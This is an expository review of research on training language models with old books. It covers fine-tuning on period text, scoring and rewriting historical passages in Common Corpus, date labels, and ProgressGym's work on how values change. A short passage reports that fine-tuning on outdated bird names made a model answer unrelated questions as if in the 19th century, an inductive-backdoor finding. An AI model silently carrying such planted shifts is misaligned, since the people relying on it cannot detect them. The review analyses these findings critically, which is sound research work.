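Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and a small amount of old text is enough to change how it writes. Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, on about 2,000 passages from 1905 to 1914. The divergence fell to 0.002, even lower than GPT-1914's.

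They then set a harder test with 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently a century ago. Some differences were factual, such as doctors often blaming beri-beri, a vitamin deficiency, on a fungus. Others were differences of attitude, such as descriptions of places outside Europe turning into generalisations about race. The team wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of the question-and-answer pairs for a total of $29.50, and tested it on the questions they had held back.

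Experts judged 80% of the fine-tuned model's answers plausible for 1914, against 64% for GPT-4o and 48% for GPT-4o-mini without the extra training. They found the judgments hard, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 ought to sound. So the team asked new experts to pick the real book passage from four answers to each question. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, and one of the other two answers 14%. Random guessing would have picked each answer 25% of the time.

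The fine-tuned model's imitation was good but imperfect. Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that simulating the past reliably may require pretraining on period text, because the effects of modern pretraining remain after fine-tuning. Fittschen, Li and colleagues did this for historical linguistics in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, and found that efficient methods can train useful models from scratch on fairly small historical corpora.

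*Chronologic* suggests that fine-tuning teaches period style more easily than a period point of view. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, fine-tuning a small Qwen model on period text raised the share of authentic answers it picked from 8.6% to 36.2%, close to the 39.5% of talkie's base model. On questions that asked for a whole passage from a particular social position, its share rose only from 9.5% to 14.9%, compared with talkie's 24.9%. Talkie is nearly twice as large, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

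These experiments all prompted models for period answers, so they measured how well a model expresses old views. They didn't test whether the fine-tuned model would give advice from 1914 to someone who asked an ordinary question about her own marriage.

In December 2025, Betley and co-authors reported in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that models fine-tuned on outdated names for birds went on to answer other questions as if they were in the 19th century. A list of bird names contains no moral views, so a developer who checks old fine-tuning text only for offensive statements could miss text that teaches the model to answer as someone from 1850 would.

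The finding comes from fine-tuning, which happens late in training and can use just one narrow kind of text. Old books in a pretraining corpus are mixed with modern pages, and the model then goes through post-training. The bird-name result shows that fine-tuning on a small amount of old text can change a model's answers on other subjects, but it doesn't show that old books in pretraining normally do so.

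### The age of pretraining data

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) provide the most relevant evidence on whether fine-tuning can bring a model pretrained on older text up to date. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, they pretrained four 1.5-billion-parameter models, identical except that their web text stopped in 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022. They then fine-tuned each model on five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers, using training examples from particular years, and tested it on examples from every year.

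Models did worse when their pretraining text was older or newer than the test, even if the fine-tuning examples came from the same year as the test. Each year of mismatch in pretraining lowered performance by an average of 0.41 on the study's measure, while each year of mismatch in fine-tuning lowered it by 2.84, about seven times as much. The loss from pretraining mismatch was steeper when the test was newer than the pretraining text. A much smaller model, with 20 million parameters, showed no clear effect of pretraining age, which suggests that larger models learn more about the period their text comes from.

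This is compatible with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning changed a model's stance on immigration within the first tenth of the run, because the two studies measured different things. A stance is one answer that training can push in one direction, while familiarity with a period consists of thousands of associations between names, words and events. A few thousand examples of one task don't affect most of those associations. A model could learn very quickly to say that husbands and wives are equals, and still always have the mother stay at home when it completes a story about a sick child.

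Longpre and colleagues did not test moral judgments, and their data cover only nine years. Their yearly loss can't simply be multiplied by a hundred to estimate the effect of century-old text, because the effect may not grow steadily. But their result makes it unsafe to assume that post-training removes every effect of the text's age on a model.

### Old books in a large modern mixture

If a developer added all the old books and periodicals in Common Corpus to a recent model's training data, these texts would make up 2% to 7% of the total. Simple arithmetic shows why such a small share might usually have little effect on the model's values but sometimes have a large one.

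Let *p* be the probability that a passage like the user's prompt comes from an old text. Let *a* be the share of old texts that continue such a passage with a certain old view, and *b* the share of modern texts that do. A model that has learned these proportions exactly produces the old view with probability

*P* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose the view is that a wife should defer to her husband about money, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.02. If nothing in the prompt indicates a period and old books are 5% of the corpus, *P* is 0.045 + 0.019, or about 6%. That is three times the modern rate but still low. If the user writes in Victorian English, *p* might rise to 0.95, and *P* becomes about 86%.

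A prompt's subject can have a similar effect. Old books may be 5% of the corpus but 40% of the pages on, say, how to sit with a dying relative at home, since people in rich countries now often die in hospital. *P* is then about 37%, though nothing in the prompt sounds old. So the other assumptions in old books would be most likely to come through on the same subjects where those books would teach a model most about care.

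One possible explanation for the bird-name result is that the fine-tuning raised *p* for every prompt, so that the model treated even modern questions as if they came from an old text. Real models are more complicated than the formula, though, and post-training pushes assistants strongly towards modern answers.

One experiment shows that a similar share of books can change how a model handles toxic text, such as insults and obscenities. Longpre and colleagues trained one model on the Pile, a large public corpus, and another on the same corpus without its books, which made up about 7% of it. The model trained without books had a 6.2% lower average score for generating toxic text, but after fine-tuning for the task, it was also 1.3% worse at recognising it.

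The Pile's books were not chosen for their age, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of old text. The toxicity score would also miss most outdated values, because it comes from a classifier that detects profanity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. The household manual's page on obedience is polite, so it would probably pass.

There is good evidence that models trained on the usual mixture of texts know old views and can voice them on request. *Chronologic* shows current commercial models doing both, though with some caricature. It is much less certain whether old books make an assistant act on those views. Post-training probably suppresses old views on contested subjects, such as whether women should vote, because developers write and test answers on those subjects. It seems less likely to suppress assumptions that nobody asks about, such as those about which of three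 children should give up work to look after their father.

A team could test this fairly directly by pretraining two models on the same modern corpus, adding 5% pre-1931 books to one and 5% other modern books to the other, and giving both the same post-training. The team would then ask both models hundreds of everyday questions with no date in them and count how often the answers assume that the daughter will do the nursing. Asking the same questions in slightly old-fashioned English would show how easily a cue brings back the older assumptions.

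Underwood and colleagues suggest the same kind of comparison for history. One could fine-tune models with and without the "New Woman" novels, whose heroines sought independence, and compare the models' behaviour to find out whether the novels changed attitudes to marriage. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for old books and present-day moral advice. Pretraining the two models would be expensive, but a well-funded laboratory could afford it, since Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models to study other choices of training data.

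## Can dated passages be removed, rewritten or labelled without spoiling the source?

A developer who doesn't want to wait for that experiment can delete the passages with the worst of the old views, rewrite them, put a warning or a date in front of them, or leave the text alone and correct the model with other material. Most of these options require reading every page first, which for billions of words means using an AI system.

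### Scoring two million passages

The fullest published attempt comes from Pleias, the company behind Common Corpus. Arnett and colleagues found that existing toxicity classifiers work badly on old text because they were trained on web pages. One classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.99 out of 1 to verses of Deuteronomy that forbid boiling a young goat in its mother's milk, and 0.97 to the inscription on an 18th-century French church bell. The team suspects that archaic wording caused the first score, and that capital letters and OCR errors caused the second. Lists of forbidden words also fail. In one set of newspapers, for example, "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal.

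The team therefore built its own classifier, starting with two million passages from 13 sets of books and newspapers in nine languages. Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, scored each passage from 0 to 3 on five kinds of harm: violence, and bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. A 0 means the passage is objective, even if it mentions a stereotype or a violent act, and a 1 means it implies a biased belief. A 2 means it clearly expresses such a belief, but not very aggressively and without trying to spread it. A 3 means it promotes hatred or the superiority of one group, calls for violence, or presents a stereotype persuasively.

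People scored only 15 passages, which the team used to choose Llama over two other models and to refine Llama's instructions. Llama disagreed with the human scores on some of them. For a newspaper report of a shop brawl involving four Native American men, the human scorers gave 0 for both race and violence, while Llama gave 3 for race and 2 for violence. Even if Llama had agreed on all 15, its true error rate could still have been as high as 18%, since a model with that error rate would have about a 5% chance of matching every score.

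The human scores have faults too. The paper lists the brawl's score for bias about origin as 0 in one appendix and 2 in another. Three passages carry a note about their use of the word "Chinaman", but none of them contains the word. Someone probably pasted the note from a fourth passage that does.

Running Llama on a whole corpus would be slow, so the team trained a much smaller model, Celadon, on about 640,000 of the scored passages. Celadon processes 100,000 passages in five minutes, while Llama takes almost three and a half hours.

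Celadon matches Llama's race score for 95% of test passages, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered 0 would match 92%. Arnett and colleagues therefore also report a weighted accuracy, which works out as the average of the shares that Celadon gets right at each of the four scores. For race this is

(0.977 + 0.623 + 0.696 + 0.640) / 4 = 0.734

Celadon's weighted accuracy ranges from 70% for disability to 75% for violence. It is more likely to overlook extreme racism than extreme violence. In the published counts, Celadon gave a 0 to 544 (21%) of the 2,565 test passages that Llama gave a 3 for race, but to only 4% of those that Llama gave a 3 for violence. It also found some violence in 16% of the passages that Llama gave a 0 for violence. All these figures measure agreement with Llama, not with people.

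### Keep, warn or rewrite

The pipeline adds up a passage's five scores to decide what to do with it.

| Scores | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Total of 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | Keep the passage as it is |
| Total of 4 to 6, or a single score of 3 and nothing else | Have Llama write a warning to go before it |
| Total of 7 or more | Have Llama rewrite it |

Suppose a missionary writes home in 1885 that the people around him are childlike by nature, and hints that their religion is only fear of the dark. The letter gets 2 for race, which means that it clearly expresses a biased belief, and 1 for religion. It still enters the corpus unchanged, because the total is 3 and neither score is a 3. Arnett and colleagues made the rule lenient to preserve the historical character of the texts and to allow for Llama and Celadon being oversensitive.

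One of the 15 passages that people scored has the same total. It comes from an adventure story in which a man shouts "you black hog" at another, and it got 2 for race and 1 for violence. A newspaper column that advises mothers to skip rope and cycle to stay slim got 3 for gender. Under the pipeline's rules, only the column would get a warning.

The threshold for rewriting is also higher than it looks, because no category can contribute more than 3 and a passage must therefore score in at least three categories to reach 7. An editorial calling for a lynching could get 3 for race and 3 for violence, and would then receive only a warning. Pleias' *Detoxifying the Commons*, a post about the release, estimates that about 1% of the data qualified for rewriting.

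### Courteous prejudice

A scale that gives its higher scores only to harsher language works better on web forums than on Victorian prose. For example, an essayist in 1895 might have written, "It would be a poor kindness to withdraw our rule before these provinces have learned to govern themselves." The sentence contains no insult and no open claim about race, but it assumes that the people of the provinces are unfit to govern themselves and presents foreign rule as a favour to them.

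A careful human reader could give this sentence a 3, because the top score covers promoting the superiority of one group. But Llama might score it 1, as an implied bias, and Celadon could easily fail to detect any bias. The household manual's advice that wives obey their husbands would probably get a 2 for gender at most, so it would stay in unless the same passage also scored in other categories.

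A report from a colonial battlefield is much more likely to be flagged. Llama's instructions cover text that "uncritically describes" violence, and a war correspondent who lists the dead rarely condemns the killing. The team also found that every model it tried was most sensitive to violence. So a warning might appear before the account of what an empire did but not before the essay that justified it. The filters that Henderson and colleagues tried on court opinions made a similar mistake.

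### What rewriting does to the evidence

Arnett and colleagues print two sample rewrites. Neither original would reach the threshold of 7 on the human scores, but the rewrites show what Llama does when asked to remove offensive content and keep everything else.

In one original, a correspondent describes Southern towns where Black people do all the manual work and many white people, even poor ones, refuse to do any. He calls these white people drones and says no community can support so many. Llama changed "blacks" to "laborers" and "whites" to "wealthy landowners". The rewritten passage no longer mentions race, which was the correspondent's subject. It also makes little sense, because it describes wealthy landowners who would rather face poverty than work.

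The other is a news item from about 1889 on John Mercer Langston, a Black candidate for Congress in Virginia, who argued that his opponents had stolen votes. Llama changed "stole" to "mishandled", weakening a serious accusation that the House of Representatives accepted when it seated Langston in 1890. The item also remarks, using a slur, that the administration had become good at "disposing of" Black politicians in a way that pleased white Republicans. In Llama's version, the administration is good at "addressing the concerns of African American leaders". This turns a sneering remark about sidelining Black politicians into praise for listening to them, in a phrase that few newspapers of 1889 would have used.

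Arnett and colleagues found that when a passage contains nothing except hatred, Llama rewrites the whole text "in an anti-toxic manner". A pamphlet from 1850 could then argue against its author's position and still carry the date 1850. Suppose 200 of 10,000 old documents dissent from a prejudice, and rewriting turns the 100 most hateful documents into arguments against it. The number of apparent dissenters rises by half, so rewriting 1% of a corpus could seriously mislead anyone who wanted to know how common dissent was.

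Some of the passages that Llama scored may not be old. The paper prints examples with the highest scores, all supposedly from historical American newspapers. One describes a terrorist who became radicalised online and recruits through social media. Another, a notorious anti-Catholic forgery presented as a Jesuit oath, ends with a chatbot declining a request and offering other help.

The likely cause is OCRonos, a language model that the team first used to correct OCR errors in the text. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that OCRonos can rewrite badly damaged text. If it invented some of these passages, Celadon learned partly from prejudice that no person had expressed. A few invented passages could matter most for disability, because the training set had only 325 passages with a score of 3 in that category, and both of the paper's examples of that score read like modern prose.

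### What happened to Common Corpus

Accounts of what Pleias did next differ. Stasenko, in *announcing common corpus*, describes a pipeline "to remove or synthetically rewrite" harmful text. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that backed the release, says harmful content "has been removed". Techdirt's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* reports that material with high toxicity scores was removed. Langlais and colleagues write only that they developed a pipeline to filter the public-domain data, and they don't give the share affected in the main text.

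If Pleias only deleted passages from the corpus, the remaining ones are still their authors' work, but if it rewrote some, a mild sentence dated 1889 might have been written by Llama. A researcher who plans to quote or count such sentences as moral data should check them against the page scans.

It is also unknown whether the treatment changed any model's values. Pleias left it to future work to show that its procedure reduces harmful behaviour. Langlais and colleagues later trained two small models on Common Corpus, but tested them on grammar, story endings, and cause and effect.

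### Removing passages

Deletion has an advantage over rewriting because it attributes no new words to the old author. But an AI system still contaminates the text if it selects what to delete.

There is good evidence that crude filters delete too much writing by minorities. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a web corpus from which Google had removed every page containing a word from a blocklist. The blocklist removed about 42% of the documents that a classifier identified as African American English, compared with about 6% of those it identified as white-aligned English. It also removed many harmless pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

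Old text carries a similar risk, though nobody has measured it. Frederick Douglass describes in detail how a slaveholder whipped his aunt, and quotes the man's insults. A sermon defending slavery may contain no violence or insults. A filter as sensitive to violence as Celadon could therefore discard testimony from the few enslaved people who managed to publish, and keep the sermon.

Deletion can also make a model harder to correct afterwards. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a one-billion-parameter model on the same amount of C4 text and added different amounts from 4chan, a web forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%.

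Their reason for expecting a benefit concerns how models represent concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts have to share. If the unit vector *v*ᵢ is the direction in which the model represents concept *i*, its entanglement with the other concepts is

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over all *j* ≠ *i*

Suppressing a concept that is highly entangled with another also disturbs the other. In a tiny test model, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the entanglement. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model trained on more abuse would represent abuse more distinctly, so developers could suppress it with less damage.

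The table shows how toxic the models' writing was on one test, scored from 0 to 100. Steering means finding the direction that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushing the model away from the toxic side as it writes.

| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
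| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained on 4chan data was worse at first but better after every correction, although fine-tuning made little difference. Strong steering lowered the score to 2.6 but noticeably damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. With steering, the benefit was greatest at around 10% 4chan data and shrank beyond that.

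If a developer added all of Common Corpus's old books to a recent model's training data, their share would be close to the amounts of 4chan text that helped here. That may not be reason enough to keep them all, because the assumptions in old books may be harder for a model to separate from other text. Abuse on 4chan is explicit, and a model can easily learn it as a distinct kind of text. The assumption that a daughter will do the nursing appears in kind letters and good novels, so the model may not learn a separate direction for it. To steer a model away from that assumption, a team would first need labelled examples of it, which no toxicity classifier provides.

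Removal has worked well for a different kind of content. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later fine-tuning on such material, with no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. The two results are compatible because deleting instructions for growing a pathogen helps keep a model from learning how to do it, but a model needs to see some contempt to recognise it. The same is true of most superseded values, which an assistant has to understand to discuss history or to notice them in a user's family.

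### Adding the date

Instead of an opinion about a passage, a developer could attach a fact, such as when the author wrote it. Date conditioning means training a model with each document's date attached, so that it can link a view to its period. A labelled passage from the household manual might look like this:

> Written: 1900. Printed: 1903. Kind: household manual. Place: Boston. Text: A prudent wife will lay the doctor's bill before her husband once he has dined, and abide by his decision.

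Unlike an ordinary model, which learns the probability of the words alone, a date-conditioned model learns their probability given a date label. With the proportions assumed earlier for wifely deference, it could learn a probability of 0.9 for deference after "Written: 1900" and 0.02 after "Written: 2026". An assistant's developer would then put the current date before every conversation.

The label has separate fields for writing and printing because the two dates can be far apart. Bentham's essay, written in 1785 and first printed in 1978, would carry both dates, and a statute could carry its start and end dates. The label also has to be repeated throughout each book, since training programs cut books into pieces and a model may be trained on page 212 without the title page. A 20-token label before every 2,000 tokens would make the corpus only 1% longer.

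There is decent evidence that models can use date labels when recalling facts. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2022), Dhingra and colleagues trained models on news from 2010 to 2018 with the year in front of each text. These models recalled facts that change, such as which club a footballer plays for, better than models trained without the years.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested labels on a larger scale in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put each page's web address before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so the models would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched one trained in the usual way with 33% less data. Putting "wikipedia.org" before a prompt also reduced harmful output, presumably because the model had learned that Wikipedia rarely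 contains harmful text.

For an assistant trained partly on old books, it seems better to use only modern text in that final stage without labels. The model would then take a missing label as a sign of the present. If the stage included old and modern texts in their usual proportions, the model might treat an undated question as possibly coming from 1900. Nobody appears to have tried a modern-only final stage with a corpus that includes historical books.

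Labels can also make a model perform worse. Higuchi and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages with and without labels. When the models were later given unlabelled prompts, labelled training helped if the prompt was long enough to reveal what kind of text it was, and hurt if the prompt was short. A woman who asks in one line whether she should take a job in another city gives the model little evidence of the year, which is another reason for the developer to supply the date.

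A related method is to label each passage by its toxicity. Li and colleagues tried two versions as comparisons. In one, a sentence before each text classed it as toxic or not, and the prompt later asked for a non-toxic post. The toxicity score on the test in the table was 19.0, compared with 41.4 for the unlabelled clean model, but on a second test it was 30.1 against 31.2, hardly any improvement. A toxicity label also requires a judgement about what is obsolete, usually made by an AI system, whereas a date can come from a librarian's catalogue card.

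Labels may also limit how far the effects of fine-tuning spread. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Spanish answers in capital letters, with an instruction to always speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the model still used capitals but mostly answered in English, apparently because it had learned to link the Spanish to the instruction. A developer who fine-tunes a model on old etiquette manuals could similarly add an instruction to answer as a writer of 1859 would. This might prevent the kind of spillover that fine-tuning on outdated bird names caused.

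The worst drawback of date labels for moral data is that the manual's good and bad pages have the same date. If a model learns from the label that wifely obedience belongs to 1900, it may also learn that the advice on sitting up with a feverish patient belongs there. The developer would then have taught the model not to apply the lessons in care that the old books were included to provide. A test of date conditioning should therefore measure how much of the nursing advice the model still gives under a 2026 label, as well as how far it stops recommending obedience.

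Catalogue errors like those that caused TypewriterLM's leaks would also teach the model false links between views and periods. Many of Harvard's books have no usable date, but Common Corpus records the year of creation in its metadata, so a team could start with that.

### Surrounding old text with answers to it

A developer can also leave the old page alone and add other pages that respond to it. The most developed version of this idea is *Safety Pretraining* (2025), in which Maini, Goyal and colleagues filtered harmful web text and had language models rewrite unsafe pages as safer accounts that explain the subject and its dangers. They also added dialogues that refuse harmful requests and lessons that give the moral reasons, and they marked unsafe text with a special tag so that the model could avoid continuations it associated with the tag. Together these steps cut the rate at which attacks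 drew a harmful answer from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on general tasks.

This is strong evidence for small models and for web text about obvious dangers. It is weak evidence for a courteous page from 1900, where there is no request to refuse. The method would also give up most of the independence from machine influence that old books were chosen for, because a present-day model writes the explanations and moral lessons. The originals could stay intact in a separate file, but the trained model would have learned from both the originals and the added text.

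Scholarly editions already contain a great deal of suitable context, written by people, in introductions and notes that explain an author's prejudices. The imagined 1965 essay about a Victorian novelist's Jewish moneylender is an example. A developer who wants a general model to understand the novel could include the essay with it, correctly dated, and no chatbot would have shaped either text. The main obstacle is copyright, since most such editions are from after 1930.

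*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, reports that adding many documents about well-behaved AI systems to pretraining reduced a measure of bad behaviour from 45% to 9%. It also reports that the effect weakened during post-training but did not disappear. Those documents described how AI systems behave, so the result may not carry over to stories about how families share out the nursing.

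The other choice is to leave everything to post-training. This can quickly change a stance, as with immigration, but the model may still be able to draw on the older material. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further training on harmless text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but some prompts still led them to produce it. Those models are now very old, but the concern still applies because a user who writes in old-fashioned English gives the model that kind of prompt without meaning to. The new stance may also come from another chatbot.

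### How archives handle offensive records

Archivists faced this problem long before anyone trained a language model on their collections. In 2021 the US National Archives added a notice to its online catalogue, warning that some records contain racist, sexist or otherwise harmful views and explaining that the Archives' job is to preserve them and make them available. Many university libraries have similar statements. All of these notices leave the records unaltered and in the collection.

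Archivists sometimes change their own descriptions of a photograph, but they leave the photograph and any words on it unchanged. If a cataloguer used a slur in a description in 1950, a colleague today may write a new one and keep the old one on file so that researchers can see what changed. A pipeline could likewise store the original text, the descriptive label and any warning in separate fields. A later developer who disagreed with the warnings could then drop them, but couldn't undo a rewrite that had overwritten the original text.

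A general notice would probably do little for a model. A person can read it once and keep it in mind while reading. If the same notice precedes every old document in training, the model can learn from it only that the document is old, and a date would show that more precisely. The notice is also the same for a page on fever as for a page on obedience, so it doesn't help the model treat them differently.

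Evidence on human readers is also discouraging, although it concerns distress rather than belief. A meta-analysis by Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) found that trigger warnings did not reduce people's distress at the material that followed. Evidence on whether a notice makes readers less likely to absorb a prejudice would be a better guide to what a label might do in training.

### What nobody has tested

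| Method | Independence from AI | Old views removed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion by a classifier | An AI system selects what stays | Open hatred, but few polite assumptions | Good for dangerous knowledge; mixed for toxic text |
| Rewriting by a model | Lost in every rewritten passage | Insults, and sometimes the facts | Two sample rewrites from Arnett and colleagues |
| AI-written warnings | Original intact, with AI opinion beside it | None from the text | Toxicity labels helped on one test of two |
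| Catalogue dates | Kept | None from the text; possibly from undated advice | Good for facts; none for morals |
| Added context | Kept if people write it, mostly lost if a model does | None from the text; possibly from advice | Strong for harmful web text |
| Post-training | Usually lost | Stances on contested subjects | Strong for stances; weak for unstated assumptions |
| Archive-style notice | Kept if people write it | None | None for models |

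No published experiment appears to have applied any of these methods to historical moral text, trained a model on the result, and then measured the moral advice it gives. The evidence comes from web forums, news, biology and artificial languages. The argument for dates is that they take little work to add and leave the original text alone, so a mistake is easy to undo. Rewriting has no comparable argument in its favour, since it damages the source most and has the least evidence behind it.

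A larger set of human scores would be a useful first step, because Celadon's accuracy is known only by comparison with Llama. At five minutes a passage, a historian could score 1,000 passages in about 83 hours, or two working weeks. A second historian could score the same passages to find where even experts disagree about whether a sentence from 1895 expresses a prejudice or only mentions one.

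## Can a model learn from old texts how values change?

Scoring, labelling and deleting passages are all ways to keep old views out of a model's advice. Another proposal is to keep the old views and use their dates. If a corpus includes what people in each century thought about torture or wives' obedience, a model might learn from it how moral views change, without anyone having to treat any one century's view as correct.

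### ProgressGym

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the most ambitious attempt to teach models how values change, in *ProgressGym*. They want to prevent value lock-in, especially of present-day moral errors that nobody has noticed yet. They propose progress alignment, which means training AI systems to emulate how people have improved their moral views.

They collected 38 gigabytes of text, almost all in English, dating from 1221 to 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they continued pretraining two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on that century's text. They then fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 had judged timeless and free of moral opinion. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of those nine centuries.

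To measure a model's values, the team asked it 5,104 multiple-choice questions and turned the answers into scores on 19 dimensions. Some dimensions cover choices between moral rules, such as not deceiving people. Others cover the weight a model gives to considerations such as loyalty, or its general outlook, from traditional to postmodern. The team tried to remove questions tied to one period, but at least one remained, about whether a student who missed a graded assignment should invent a family tragedy.

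An AI system in ProgressGym moves forward one century at a time and faces one of three tasks:

- In PG-Follow, it sees which answers the current century's model prefers and has to match that century's values.
- In PG-Predict, it sees the same evidence but earns more credit for matching later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, it also influences the simulated people, who learn partly from the next century's answers and partly from the AI system's own. The score depends on how far these people advance along the historical path, so an AI system that keeps repeating old values holds them back.

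Each of the three scores is a sum of cosine similarities between lists of 19 numbers. A perfect score is 8 for following and 45 for each of the other tasks.

### Following a trend or extending it

Qiu and colleagues tried two approaches. Lifelong alignment trains the AI system on each century's preferences as that century arrives. Extrapolative alignment forecasts the preferences of a later century and trains the system on the forecast. They hope that an assistant whose values are slightly ahead of its users' won't keep the users' values from changing.

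The forecast uses differences between successive centuries. Let ω_*i* be the preferences of century *i*. The first difference is ∇ω_*i* = ω_*i* − ω_*i*−1, and ∇^*M* means taking differences *M* times in a row. If *n* is the latest century observed, the forecasts ω̃ for the next *K* centuries are the values that satisfy

∇^*M* ω̃_*i* = 0 for *n* + 1 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* + *K*

Suppose support for a view rises from 20% to 50% over a century. If the second difference is zero, support rises by the same amount every century, so the forecast for the next century is 2 × 50 − 20 = 80%. The forecast for the century after that is 2 × 80 − 50 = 110%, which is impossible.

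The paper uses *M* inconsistently. In the equation as printed, *M* = 1 makes the first difference zero, so the forecast repeats the last observation. In the appendix's theorem, a forecast of order *M* is a polynomial of degree *M* through the latest *M* + 1 points, so *M* = 1 gives the straight line in the example and *M* = 2 gives a parabola. A polynomial of degree *M* has zero differences of order *M* + 1, so the orders in the equation and the theorem differ by one. A footnote is consistent with the theorem, because it treats lifelong alignment as order 0. The "first-order" method in the experiments was therefore probably the straight line, though only the team's code could confirm this.

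A parabola can overshoot much faster than a straight line. A parabola through 10%, 20% and 50% in successive centuries reaches 100% in the next century and 170% in the one after.

ProgressGym extrapolates preferences between pairs of answers, so it avoids impossible percentages. It scores a preference for one answer as +1 and for the other as −1. If the score goes from −1 in one century to +1 in the next, a straight line reaches +3 in the third, and the program puts three copies of that pair into the training data. It uses at most five copies. A score beyond +1 or −1 therefore makes the model train more on a view that has recently changed, whether or not the change will continue.

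Another way to keep a percentage below 100 is to extrapolate the odds. If support rises from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 50% (1 to 1), the odds have quadrupled. If they quadruple twice more, support reaches 80% and then 94%. But this method can still be badly wrong. In Gallup's series on interracial marriage, a straight line through the approval figures for 1958 and 1968 (4% and 20%) gives 57% for 1991, fairly close to the actual 48%. Extrapolating the odds gives 94%, which approval took another 30 years to reach. A forecaster using either method in 1930 would not have foreseen that support for eugenics was about to collapse.

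### What the experiments found

The team combined each approach with two standard preference-training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns which answers people prefer, and training pushes the main model towards answers the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the main model on the pairs of answers without a reward model. In the table, "iterative" means each century's training continues from the previous century's result, and "independent" means it restarts from the original model.

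| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Coevolve, RLHF | Coevolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, iterative | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 | 38.65 | 36.65 |
| Lifelong, independent | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.84 | 31.34 | not run | not run |
| First-order, iterative | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.09 | 31.33 | failed | 36.54 |
| First-order, independent | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.16 | 31.00 | not run | not run |
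| Second-order, iterative | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.07 | 30.07 | failed | 38.96 |
| Second-order, independent | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.49 | 29.81 | not run | not run |

In every column, either lifelong alignment or second-order extrapolation scores better than first-order extrapolation. Qiu and colleagues take this as a hint that moral progress is more complicated than it seems. But the second-order method also extrapolated two centuries ahead instead of one, so comparing it with the first-order method doesn't isolate the effect of the order.

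Extrapolation's best result is in the last column, where the second-order method scored 38.96 and lifelong alignment scored 36.65. But with DPO, lifelong alignment did best on PG-Predict, the task that most directly tests foresight. The gaps there are small, and the table gives only one score per combination, with no error bars.

Many of the lowest scores came from models that could no longer follow instructions, rather than from bad forecasts. Repeated RLHF sometimes destroyed this ability, and the team scored those rounds as zero. Qiu and colleagues describe their results as "merely exploratory and far from conclusive", and they ran these experiments only on the smaller models.

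### How historical the century models are

A more basic problem is that every century model began as Llama 3, which had already learned from a vast amount of modern text. Further training on 13th-century documents doesn't erase what it learned. When someone asked the larger 13th-century model about God and the king, its answer was that "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". This reads like a modern encyclopaedia, since a subject of Henry III would be unlikely to answer by generalising about many monarchies.

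Qiu and colleagues concede that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical value trends. Models from distant centuries generally differed more in worldview than models from neighbouring centuries, as one would hope. But all nine models were very similar on moral foundations such as care and fairness. The team suggests that basic morality may have been stable, but the models' shared starting point could also explain the similarity.

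Modern AI also altered the training text. The team used Mistral-7B, a small modern language model, to clean the documents and told it to translate old or foreign language into modern English. One sample from 1491 now begins "When one of the lucky ones shall die". It appears to come from William Caxton's *Ars moriendi*, a guide to dying well, which refers to anyone who "of likelihood" shall die. If so, Mistral mistranslated "of likelihood", meaning "probably", as "lucky". Another sample is dated 1269 but is a much later English translation of a Latin work about St Francis, with a modern transcriber's note still attached.

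The mix of sources also changes over time. Legal documents from the Pile of Law make up about 69% of the characters in the corpus. Another 18% come from Early English Books Online, which covers books only up to 1700. Part of any difference between the 17th-century and 20th-century models may therefore reflect the difference between religious and legal writing, rather than a change in values. Qiu and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the corpus's narrow range of cultures.

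Even perfect century models would give only nine data points, all from a single history. A forecaster can try many formulas on nine points and find one that fits by luck. Shorter periods would give more points, but neighbouring decades share many writers, so the points would be far from independent.

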